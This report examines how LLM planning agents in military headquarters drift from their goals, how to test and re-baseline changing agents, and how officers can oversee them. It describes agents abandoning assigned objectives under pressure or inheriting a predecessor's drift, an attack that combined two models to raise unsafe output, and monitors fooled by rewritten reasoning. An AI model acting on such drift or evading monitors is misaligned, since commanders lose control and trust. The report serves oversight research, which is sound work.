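An agent can stop following its instructions even while they remain in its context window, a problem called goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment firm. They told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails favouring the opposite goal. They tested four models, which are now old, with 20 runs in each condition.

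The drift score was the share of money an agent invested according to its goal without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profits. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only goal greatly reduced the drift.

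That stronger wording was not enough when agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. The longer they had pursued the temporary goal, the more they drifted. Replacing that period with meaningless text of the same length greatly reduced drift in most cases, so conversation length was probably not the main cause. Arike and colleagues think the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, but describe the evidence as suggestive.

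In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift across the investment tests. A replacement model brought in during an exercise may therefore inherit the old model's mistakes if it receives the earlier conversation. An early test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

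Some of the models in Menon and colleagues' tests recognised the right goal and bought the right new stocks, but did not sell the old ones. A supply agent could similarly send new fuel to the right depot but leave earlier deliveries at a depot the battalion no longer uses. Staff who check only the new orders would miss this. To catch it, they could give a fresh copy of the agent only the current orders and inventory figures, then compare its complete plan with the existing one.

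Earlier choices can also make two copies of the same agent diverge. If the copies have a 1% chance of choosing differently at each step, the chance that they do so at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one copy then chooses the northern route and the other the eastern route, they will look up different roads and save different notes. Richard and colleagues use a similar case to explain how two staffs could get different plans from identical inputs without either making a mistake. The difference lasts because the copies start the next day with different notes.

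### A new priority or a misread order

Suppose the commander orders the staff to "keep the battalion able to attack by Thursday". On day three the agent switches six trucks from carrying fuel to ammunition. It could give this same order for two different reasons. It may have received a report that Red's defences are stronger than expected, so the attack will need more shells. Or it may have started to treat "able to attack" as "fully stocked with ammunition", although the battalion cannot reach Red without fuel.

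*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines task drift as a change in an agent's overall objective that nobody with authority has approved. A coding agent that updates a security library while fixing a login fault is still doing its task, but one that moves on to speeding up an unrelated database has drifted. This distinction is harder to apply to a commander's intent, which is often deliberately broad so that subordinates can adapt. Richard and colleagues warn that drift can also spread. If drift at one headquarters leads to new tasks for the units below it, the orders will look normal to those units.

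To check whether the new report caused the agent to move the trucks, staff can run several copies of the agent without the report. They can't rely on the agent's own explanation, just as they can't for a wargame ruling. The report probably caused the change if those copies leave the trucks alone, and probably didn't if they still move them about as often. Even if the report did cause the change, an officer still has to judge whether the change serves the commander's purpose. This check takes time, so it makes most sense for changes that would be hard to reverse.

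Checking only the completed plan would be easier, but it may catch goal drift too late. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this drift develops through steps that each look reasonable. By the final check, trucks may already have left and the agent may have done a great deal of work in the wrong direction.

### Labels, expiry dates and second sources

The cheapest protection against the night shift's error is a label. Instead of a single sentence, the agent would save separate fields:

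- Claim: Red battery covers eastern road
- Source: agent's inference from one radio intercept
- Certainty: unverified, about 34%
- As of: 22:00

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether such fields survive when software shortens the notes. With 60 claims and very tight word limits, labelled fields preserved the uncertainty 30% of the time with one model and 56% with another, compared with 14% and 41% when the same information was in brackets after the claim. The fields add only a few words and are worth using, but under these limits the models still lost the uncertainty in about half of cases or more. Storing the labels in a database that the model can't rewrite would avoid this loss.

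Even if a label survives, it may have little effect. In Kwon's access experiments, an "unverified" tag had no effect on two of the five models. A stronger instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but it also made the models refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory to check, all three decided every case correctly. For the Red battery, the equivalent check is a drone flight or a call to a patrol, which takes time and equipment and works only if the second source doesn't repeat the same guess.

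More elaborate memory systems keep original evidence separate from the claims an agent bases on it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scored 48.3 out of 100 on a test of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next-best system. A language model has to do extra work to write notes this way, and the score shows that many answers were still wrong or incomplete.

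Expiry dates help because even a correctly labelled note becomes less reliable with age. Suppose a battery has a 10% chance of leaving its position each hour. After eight hours, the chance that it has stayed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The chance that the night shift's battery was there and still covers the road at 06:00 is then about 15%, assuming that any move would take it out of range. A four-hour expiry date would have prompted a new check before the day shift used the note. However, any expiry date will also remove some notes that are still right, which staff then have to check again.

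Recording what each note depends on lets software withdraw the note as soon as its basis fails. In Wang and colleagues' tests, discarding all earlier approvals after any failure was equally safe but required 32% more checks. Selective withdrawal works only if the agent records the dependencies correctly. When dependency information arrived in a different conversation from the approval, the share of unsafe items published rose from 0.3% to between 9.4% and 22.1%. Military reports often arrive separately, so a headquarters should expect results closer to the higher figures unless staff enter the dependencies themselves.

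Corrections also have to reach every copy. If an officer deletes the note about the battery, the later note that the eastern road is closed may remain, along with copies held by other agents. Richard and colleagues identify the delay in spreading corrections as a particular problem in military operations, because units may act on an old copy before the correction arrives.

### Resets, outside records and restated orders

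Staff can clear the conversation between turns and restart the agent from the current orders and situation. This frees space in the context window and removes old plans that might anchor new ones. It also removes the staff's reasons for rejecting earlier options, so the agent may propose them again. A reset does not help with the Red battery if the agent reloads the same note. A shift change is a good time for a reset because the outgoing officers can check the saved notes before they leave, although this adds work when they are most tired.

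Facts that matter throughout the exercise should be stored outside the model. The staff college kept units, locations and tasks in a spreadsheet, so the agent did not have to recover them from a long conversation. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), software stored ten facts outside a coding agent's conversation and put them back into its context window when needed. The agent recalled all ten, while its own final summary contained none. This was a single case, but the advantage is plausible because the software did not rely on the agent to choose what to remember.

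Saving everything is less useful. Salle and colleagues gave agents a file containing the full earlier conversation, but their scores did not improve on any of the tests. The agents still had to find the right facts in a large archive when they needed them. A structured record avoids that problem, but somebody has to keep it current, and information that does not fit its columns can be lost. A wrong grid reference may also be more convincing in an official table than in a conversation.

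When a planning agent summarizes its context, preserving the commander's orders matters most. *RECAP* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its original task instructions word for word after every summary. A planning agent could do the same with the objective and all prohibitions, though this would use some of its context window. Menon and colleagues found that clearer instructions helped some models much more than others, so keeping the orders word for word reduces goal drift but does not reliably prevent it.

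*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that no longer has its goal in its context window and one that has the goal but has lost track of what it refers to. Repeating the order does not fix the second problem. If the order is to "protect the crossing" and engineers have since opened a second one, the agent could protect the wrong crossing however often it reads the order. Adding a grid reference would help more.

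Restating an outdated order can also do harm. If the commander changes the priority from fuel to ammunition in a conversation on day three, software that keeps inserting the day-one order will pull the agent back to the old priority. One officer therefore needs to be responsible for updating the written objective whenever the commander changes it, even if the change is only spoken.

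## Testing a system that keeps changing

Before an exercise, testers might run a supply-planning agent 300 times and find no serious failure. By day three of the exercise, the agent has new notes, a ferry timetable and perhaps a new model, and the commander needs to know whether the test results still apply. Richard and colleagues break this question into three parts. The claim states what must hold, such as "the agent will not send a truck over a bridge too weak to carry it". The evidence is what testers observed in the 300 runs. The argument explains why runs on a test network last month apply to the agent in use today.

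Engineers call the combination of a claim, its supporting evidence and the argument connecting them an assurance case. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part for agents, because the results may be accurate and the paperwork complete even when the agent in use no longer matches the one that passed testing. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, adds that assurance provides confidence, not a guarantee. Testers who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough, so a commander should ask how difficult the 300 test scenarios were.

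### What 300 clean runs can show

If every run has the same chance p of a serious failure and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can solve for the failure rate that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the true rate is below this value.

| Runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
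|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

An agent that writes 50 plans a day and fails at the 1% limit would make a serious mistake about every other day. Stricter claims also require many more test cases. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that decide some cases alone and pass the rest to people. Their Bayesian version of the rule requires at least 58 error-free cases to support 95% accuracy, 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%.

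The formula fails if the runs share a state. Suppose the team does 30 runs a night for ten nights, and each night's runs use that night's notes. If one bad note would make all 30 runs fail, the team has only ten independent results, and ten results without a failure only support an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate. The runs are usually less closely linked than this. A standard approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of runs in a group and r is the correlation between them. With r = 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.8%.

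Restoring the same saved state before every run removes this link, but the result then covers only that state, not the system after a later change to its memory, tools or weights. If staff connect a ferry timetable and a tenth of the new plans use ferries, the old runs provide no evidence about those plans. Even if road plans still fail at most 1% of the time, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. This would require every ferry plan to fail, which nobody expects but the test doesn't rule out. Retraining also changes the weights that produce the road plans, so the 1% limit may no longer hold for them.

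A small change can cause a system to miss a target it had narrowly met. Brom and Weigang let a commercial model called Jev decide English requests on its own whenever its confidence was above a threshold set for 95% accuracy. It achieved 96.2%, a margin of 1.2 percentage points. They then used the same threshold in 51 other language versions. Jev still met the target in the eight where accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points, but missed it in the other 43. A planning agent that barely meets its target may also miss it after a minor change in how units write their reports.

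### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues looked for such gaps in 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if the document described what to examine, at what stage and against what standard. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system, keeping only assumptions that the description stated or directly implied. This left eight assumptions in four groups.

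| Group | What testers assume | How a planning agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort its behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack both count as "reassignments", but only one exposes the attack |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs it will receive | The agent chooses which reports to look up |
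| Specifiability | Its connections to other systems are fixed | An ally's agent joins, with its own rules of engagement |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one process | Shared notes or an early choice of road affect many later steps |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The notes grow while the version number stays the same |
| Stability | Its goal is fixed | The agent starts protecting the bridge at the battalion's expense |
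| Composability | Parts that pass alone behave the same way together | Supply, strike and reconnaissance agents each assume a different timetable |
| Supervisability | A person can understand it and intervene in time | It proposes changes faster than officers can check them |

There is already some experimental evidence of the composability problem. Richard and colleagues cite a security experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but succeeded 43% of the time by combining them. The attacker was deliberately exploiting the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often agents in a headquarters would fail, but it does show that models that pass tests separately can fail when combined.

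Most of the framework has weaker support. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent themselves. They interviewed about a dozen specialists, chosen through personal contacts. They worked from public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and experienced testers may use unwritten methods. They did not assess remedies for supervisability, which would need experiments with people. The review is therefore a good guide to what is missing from published practice, but not to how often the gaps cause failures.

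### Freezing, replaying and comparing

A test team can partly manage a changing system by limiting what changes and measuring the changes that remain. Before the exercise, the team freezes a version of the system. The model's name alone does not identify that version. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the other parts to record, including prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow and monitoring settings. If the team also froze the agent's records, the agent would keep planning with the fuel stocks from day one. Richard and colleagues describe a compromise in which the parts that take actions stay fixed while the memory can change.

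The team then saves the agent's full state, including its notes, conversation and available records, and does so again at every shift change. Richard and colleagues find that deployed systems rarely record where each stored item came from, which makes it harder to trace a change in behaviour to a particular note.

After any change, the team replays a fixed set of scenarios, such as 40 resupply problems that each contain a known trap. Restoring the saved state after each scenario prevents the agent from carrying answers over to later tests. To help isolate the cause of a failure, the team can also replay the exact tool outputs from the original run. However, a changed agent may request a report that the original agent never requested, and the recording will contain no reply.

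Two runs with the same setup can produce different plans, so the team also has to measure how much results normally vary between runs. Suppose the frozen agent misses the delivery deadline in 10 of 100 runs and the current agent in 16 of 100. The difference is six percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.7, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 runs each and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and the difference is clear. According to research that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported improvements for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

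During the exercise, a copy of the frozen version can run beside the adapted one and receive a sample of the same live requests, without sending any orders. Two copies of the frozen version might themselves choose different roads in 12 of 100 cases, so if the frozen and adapted versions differ in 18, that is only 6 more than without adaptation. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, so an officer has to review the disagreements, but this is much less work than checking every plan.

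The team should agree in advance on limits that trigger a fallback. Some are rules that ordinary software can enforce before an order goes out, such as blocking any truck heavier than the bridge's limit. Others are rates, such as returning to the frozen version if officers reject more than 15% of plans in a day. Rates need a fixed baseline, because an alarm that sounds only when errors rise five points from the day before can miss a rise of two points a day, from 5% to 25% in ten days. Restoring an old state discards everything the agent has learned since, including correct reports.

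### Giving test evidence an expiry date

*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that a claim can go out of date without the system ever failing a test, because nobody has repeated the test. *R-BED* proposes a register that links each claim to the version and conditions tested, an owner and a date for review. For the Arden exercise, an entry might read:

- Claim: fewer than 1% of plans break a bridge's weight limit
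- Evidence: 300 independent runs with no failures
- Valid for: version 4, road convoys only
- Owner: the exercise's test officer
- Review by day 5, expires on day 10
- Retest after: a new model, a new transport tool or a change to the weight rules

Under *R-BED*, existing evidence can remain valid after a change. A new colour on the map display needs only a note in the register. If staff add a source of road reports, someone should review whether the claim still holds. A change to the ferry timetable requires rerunning the plans that use ferries, and a new model probably requires rerunning the full set. After the retest, the team saves the new results as the baseline, which is called re-baselining. It should also keep the old baseline, because otherwise a series of small, approved declines could go unnoticed.

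Choosing expiry dates for test results is largely guesswork. Richard and colleagues list how much change should prompt a retest, a rollback or withdrawal as a main unsolved problem. An expiry date is still useful because someone then has to decide whether to rely on old results.

### Retraining compared with more human review

Testing shows that a system has got worse, but not what to do about it. Brom and Weigang compared several ways to respond to such a decline using Laya, a small model that chose among five possible meanings for a user's request. Laya decided alone when its confidence passed a threshold and sent the other requests to a person. At least 95% of the decisions it made alone were supposed to be right.

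Brom and Weigang tested three kinds of change, running 60 streams of 9,000 requests for each. In the first set new subjects appeared, in the second the language switched from Portuguese to English, and in the third two pairs of meanings swapped labels. The change came somewhere between the 3,000th and 5,000th request. They checked accuracy in blocks of 500 requests, and the table shows the share of blocks after the change in which accuracy fell below 95%.

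| Response | New subjects | New language | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94% | 3% | 96% |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 26% | 62% |
| Retrain when audits suggest a fault | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Reset the review threshold every block, without retraining | 37% | 0% | 21% |

The new language barely affected the frozen model, and in that case retraining on a schedule broke the promise far more often than leaving the model alone. Under the two changes that did degrade the model, resetting the threshold worked best because it sent more of the doubtful requests to people. It also had the lowest average penalty of the four approaches under both changes, with each wrong decision weighted ten times as heavily as a review and no penalty for retraining.

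That method needed a lot of human work. People labelled 302 of every 1,000 requests when new subjects appeared and 572 when labels were swapped, compared with 110 and 133 for audit-triggered retraining. But with audits, the first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after new subjects began to appear. The audits checked only about 25 of the model's own decisions per block. Even if all 25 were correct, that would only support an error rate below 11%, so such a small sample is slow to reveal that the error rate has exceeded the promised 5%.

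In Brom and Weigang's planned comparison, audit-triggered retraining did not beat scheduled retraining, the best alternative from their tuning runs. They compared audit-triggered retraining with threshold-setting only after seeing the results, so that finding needs to be repeated. The task was also much simpler than planning, and the reviewers always had the right answer, which officers can supply for a fuel count but not for an enemy's intentions. A planning agent would also need a useful confidence score, but the AI judges in Epstein's wargame study never answered that they were unsure.

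### Whether to freeze or adapt

Freezing a version means that staff use the same system that was tested and don't have to relearn its usual mistakes. But conditions in the exercise can still become different from those in the test. Laya's weights did not change when new subjects arrived, for example, but its guarantee still failed in 94% of blocks.

An adapted system may fit the new conditions better, but there is less evidence at first that it is reliable. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) treats improving a system and restoring its assurance as separate tasks, each requiring its own resources. A planning system that retrains overnight may be better by morning, before anyone has shown that it is. Comparing it with the approved version is quicker than assessing it from scratch, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes such comparisons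 in its pattern for systems that keep changing. The comparison supports only the claim that the new version is no worse, which gives little assurance if the old one was already failing.

For an exercise of a week or two, freezing the weights, prompts and tools is the better default. Records should keep updating, and staff should review more plans when errors rise. Developers can train an adapted copy in parallel and switch to it during a planned pause if it passes the replayed scenarios. The case for adapting is stronger in a long campaign, because extra review cannot make up for a model that no longer suits the war. Even with the threshold reset every block, Laya failed to meet its guarantee in 37% of the blocks after new subjects appeared. Brom and Weigang conclude that when performance declines this much, people should decide what to do about the model itself.

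### Which claims the methods can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that current public methods cannot support broad claims about an agent, but could support narrower ones as the methods mature.

| Claim | Support today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In these scenarios, this version breaks the weight limit in under 1% of runs | Good | 300 clean, independent runs are enough |
| The agent cannot send an order that breaks the limit | Good for simple rules | Software can block the order, if the bridge record is right |
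| Its plans vary no more than they did on day one | Partial | Teams can measure variation but have no agreed limit |
| It reached its plan by sound steps | Partial | People can check the steps, but slowly |
| Agents that passed separately will work well together | Poor | The team needs its own test, and another when a member changes |
| It will plan well in any campaign | None | No set of scenarios represents every campaign |

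Automated judges could make checking steps faster, but they need testing too. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Judges are therefore more useful for picking out runs that a person should read than for certifying an agent.

Makers of self-driving cars narrow their claims by listing the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. A headquarters could similarly approve an agent only for road resupply behind the front line. A military list would be harder to write because the enemy has a reason to create conditions that are not on it.

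### Current US, UK and NATO guidance

The main American rules for operational testing of AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), do not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, the systems most likely to draft plans. The manual says it will be updated when test procedures for them mature. Many of its requirements would still suit a planning system that keeps changing. Test plans must record when models train, including during test events, and programme managers must set criteria for new tests after a system enters service. Testers must also support monitoring that allows a system to be returned to an earlier version.

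The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. It acknowledges that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests, and leaves generative AI to future releases. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no newer AI test guide between the guidebook's release in February 2025 and April 2026.

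In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a significant reduction in the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, according to Everstine's *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office*. In December GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the department needed to update its test policies to support its modernisation plans. The January 2026 target of making new models available within 30 days has added to the testers' work.

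The UK's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets requirements for assurance and for an AI system's whole life, according to *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The policy's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, so outsiders can't fully judge how the policy works in practice. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer defence handbook, the AIPH, whose section on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

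Richard and colleagues' review of NATO, American and British practice finds that, in all three, published procedures for repeating tests start when someone declares a new software release. None covers how to re-baseline an agent whose behaviour has changed while its software has not. A headquarters faces this situation by day three of an exercise if its agent keeps notes.

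## Human review and command oversight

When an agent has changed since its last test, the officer who approves its plans is often the main check on it. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not prove that anyone is overseeing the system. Review is effective only if the officer has the information, skill, time and authority to reject the advice.

### What an officer can check

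Suppose the agent at Arden proposes sending 12 fuel trucks across the floating bridge at 03:00. The duty officer has to approve or reject the plan.

| What the officer needs | In the Arden case | How a headquarters can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The bridge's weight limit, with its source and date | Ask the officer to find the engineer's original report, starting from the plan |
| Skill | Enough experience of convoys to notice that the crossing will take longer than the plan allows | Plant a faulty plan and see whether the officer finds the fault |
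| Time | Ten minutes, if checking weight, timing and fuel takes ten minutes | Record how long officers spend on each plan |
| Authority | The power to reject the plan without asking permission | Look at past rejections and see whether anyone overruled them |

An officer who lacks any of these can still press the approval button, and the record will look the same as it would after a thorough review.

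Some parts of a plan are quick to check, such as whether the trucks can carry enough fuel. Nobody can confirm an assumption about what the enemy will do, such as that Red will leave a bridge alone, but an officer can find out whether the plan depends on it and what happens to the battalion if it is wrong.

Time is often the scarcest of the four. In the Air Force's DASH-2 trial, one tool produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. Reviewing that many at one minute each would take 100 hours, so keeping up would require 100 officers reading without a break. Something therefore has to filter the options first. If software passes on the best three for each of the trial's 20 or so problems, one officer can review all 60 in an hour, but the filter will have discarded 99% of the options before anyone sees them.

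Officers can check the filter by reading a random sample of the plans it discarded. If 5% of the discarded plans were better than those it kept, a sample of 60 would contain at least one of the better plans about 95% of the time. Doing this once in each phase of an exercise would be practical. Fixed rules such as weight limits are safer filters than a language model's ranking, because officers can read the rules before anyone relies on them.

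### How people respond to machine advice

Automation bias leads people to miss problems when software raises no alarm and to follow its recommendations when they are wrong. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

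Language models can have a similar effect on professionals. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against about 85% for the others. The training did not fully protect them, although the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

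Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't fully protect them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. An experienced logistics officer is probably a better reviewer than a new one, but still not an independent check after seeing the system's answer.

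Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran the large study closest to military work, an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make a staff more prone to automation bias than no course at all.

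These experiments used students, doctors and members of the public, most of them working alone. Military staff work in teams, whose members may catch each other's mistakes or may each assume that someone else has checked. There is some evidence from operations in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board task force later pointed out that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust it. The crews had seconds to decide, so the case is better evidence about training than about how long planners should take.

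A common remedy is to have the software explain its answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that adding explanations made no clear difference. Combining the two tended to help when people alone were better than the AI. Officers' review time is therefore best spent on matters they can assess better than the software can, such as how tired the drivers are.

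Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify. "The northern road avoids known Red artillery" does not meet that test unless it links to the radio intercept behind the claim, so that the officer can judge how strong the evidence is.

Reviewers also get worse as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning but only 72% by late morning. If officers' accuracy fell by the same amount, they would wrongly reject 28 of every 100 sound plans instead of 17. The figures don't cover missed cancers, which would correspond to approving bad plans.

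Mou and colleagues built software that tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and sends them a case only when they are likely to do better than the machine. In tests with simulated reviewers, it outperformed methods that assume constant human accuracy. A headquarters could use the same tracking to bring in a rested duty officer when the current one's accuracy falls, rather than giving the machine more decisions, which would remove the oversight.

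Approval rates can't show whether review is working. If 95% of plans are sound, an officer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time. Airport security tests screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into their X-ray scans, and a headquarters could test officers in the same way by planting faulty plans. If officers found 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. That estimate is imprecise but far more informative than the approval rate. The headquarters would have to make sure that a planted plan could never go out as an order.

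### Review speed in targeting

The debate over human review has gone furthest in targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". He also wrote that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. Critics doubt that leaving the final decision to humans means much if they also have only seconds to review it.

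The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems and autonomous targeting tools among its concerns. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She also questioned whether someone supervising several systems at once could spot an error soon enough to prevent harm. As an example of the pressure, she cited Ukraine, where AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes.

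This is expert testimony and does not measure how often reviewers miss errors. The witnesses came from rights groups and research institutes, and none represented the Pentagon. But their account of why review fails agrees with the experiments. It also applies to planning whenever a staff lets the software's speed determine how much time it spends on review.

### Whether US weapons rules cover planning software

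The best-known American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes the January 2023 revision as the first major update.

The rule is binding inside the Pentagon, but DefenseScoop reported that it excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Software that plans fuel convoys or judges wargame turns therefore falls outside it. Software that drafts target lists for officers to consider probably does too, although this is less clear if the software passes its choices directly to a weapon.

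CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition, under which software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some decision support under the directive, but not supply-planning software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions and describes a basic lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

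Even for weapons the directive covers, the deputy secretary can waive most of the required review by senior officials "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Oliverio's report of the hearing, two weeks after the deadline, still cited the 2023 version, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement since.

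Two other orders in the memorandum could matter more for planners because they are not limited to weapons. One calls for a policy on AI in all national security systems, with reporting requirements, also within 90 days. The other calls for standard test methods within 120 days. The memorandum also defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A headquarters could use that definition to test its own planning agent. However, the memorandum cancelled the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance, so the strength of the rules now depends on what replaces those documents.

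The White House memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties, censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and it sets no standard for checking a plan. An introduction to the assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, notes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so outsiders cannot use it to sue the government.

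Congress could write firmer rules into law. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged it to include safeguards in the 2027 defence bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### The promises for Agent Network

Much of the human oversight of Agent Network, the Pentagon project whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems, currently depends on promises. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says the project runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so it includes work that Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

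The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use. It states that the system will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will remain in charge of every decision. It also advertises options for commanders "within seconds".

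Those commitments are worth having, but outsiders have little to check them against because the announcement sets no test standard or minimum review time and names no office with the power to suspend an agent. The Pentagon's manual for operational testing of AI does not provide these standards either, since it does not yet apply to generative AI. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The department could address some of these concerns by publishing the claims it has tested, even if the results stay classified.

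### British, NATO and international arrangements

The oldest binding rules come from the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. This duty falls on people, whatever software they use, and covers planners as well as those who fire. It clearly applies to planning an artillery attack, but mostly not to planning fuel movements. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

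More recent arrangements deal with AI directly, with very different legal force.

| Arrangement | Legal force | What it means for planning software |
|---|---|---|
| UK policy on dependable AI (2024) | Mandatory within UK defence | Covers AI in general, not only weapons, and requires senior officers responsible for it |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Political commitment by members | Call for accountability, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves |
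| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law, with an exemption for systems used only for military purposes | Puts no duties on a purely military planning tool |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI (2023), led by the US | Pledge by the states that endorsed it | Includes decision support, and calls for training to reduce automation bias |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Not binding | Deals with military AI beyond weapons and asked for states' views |
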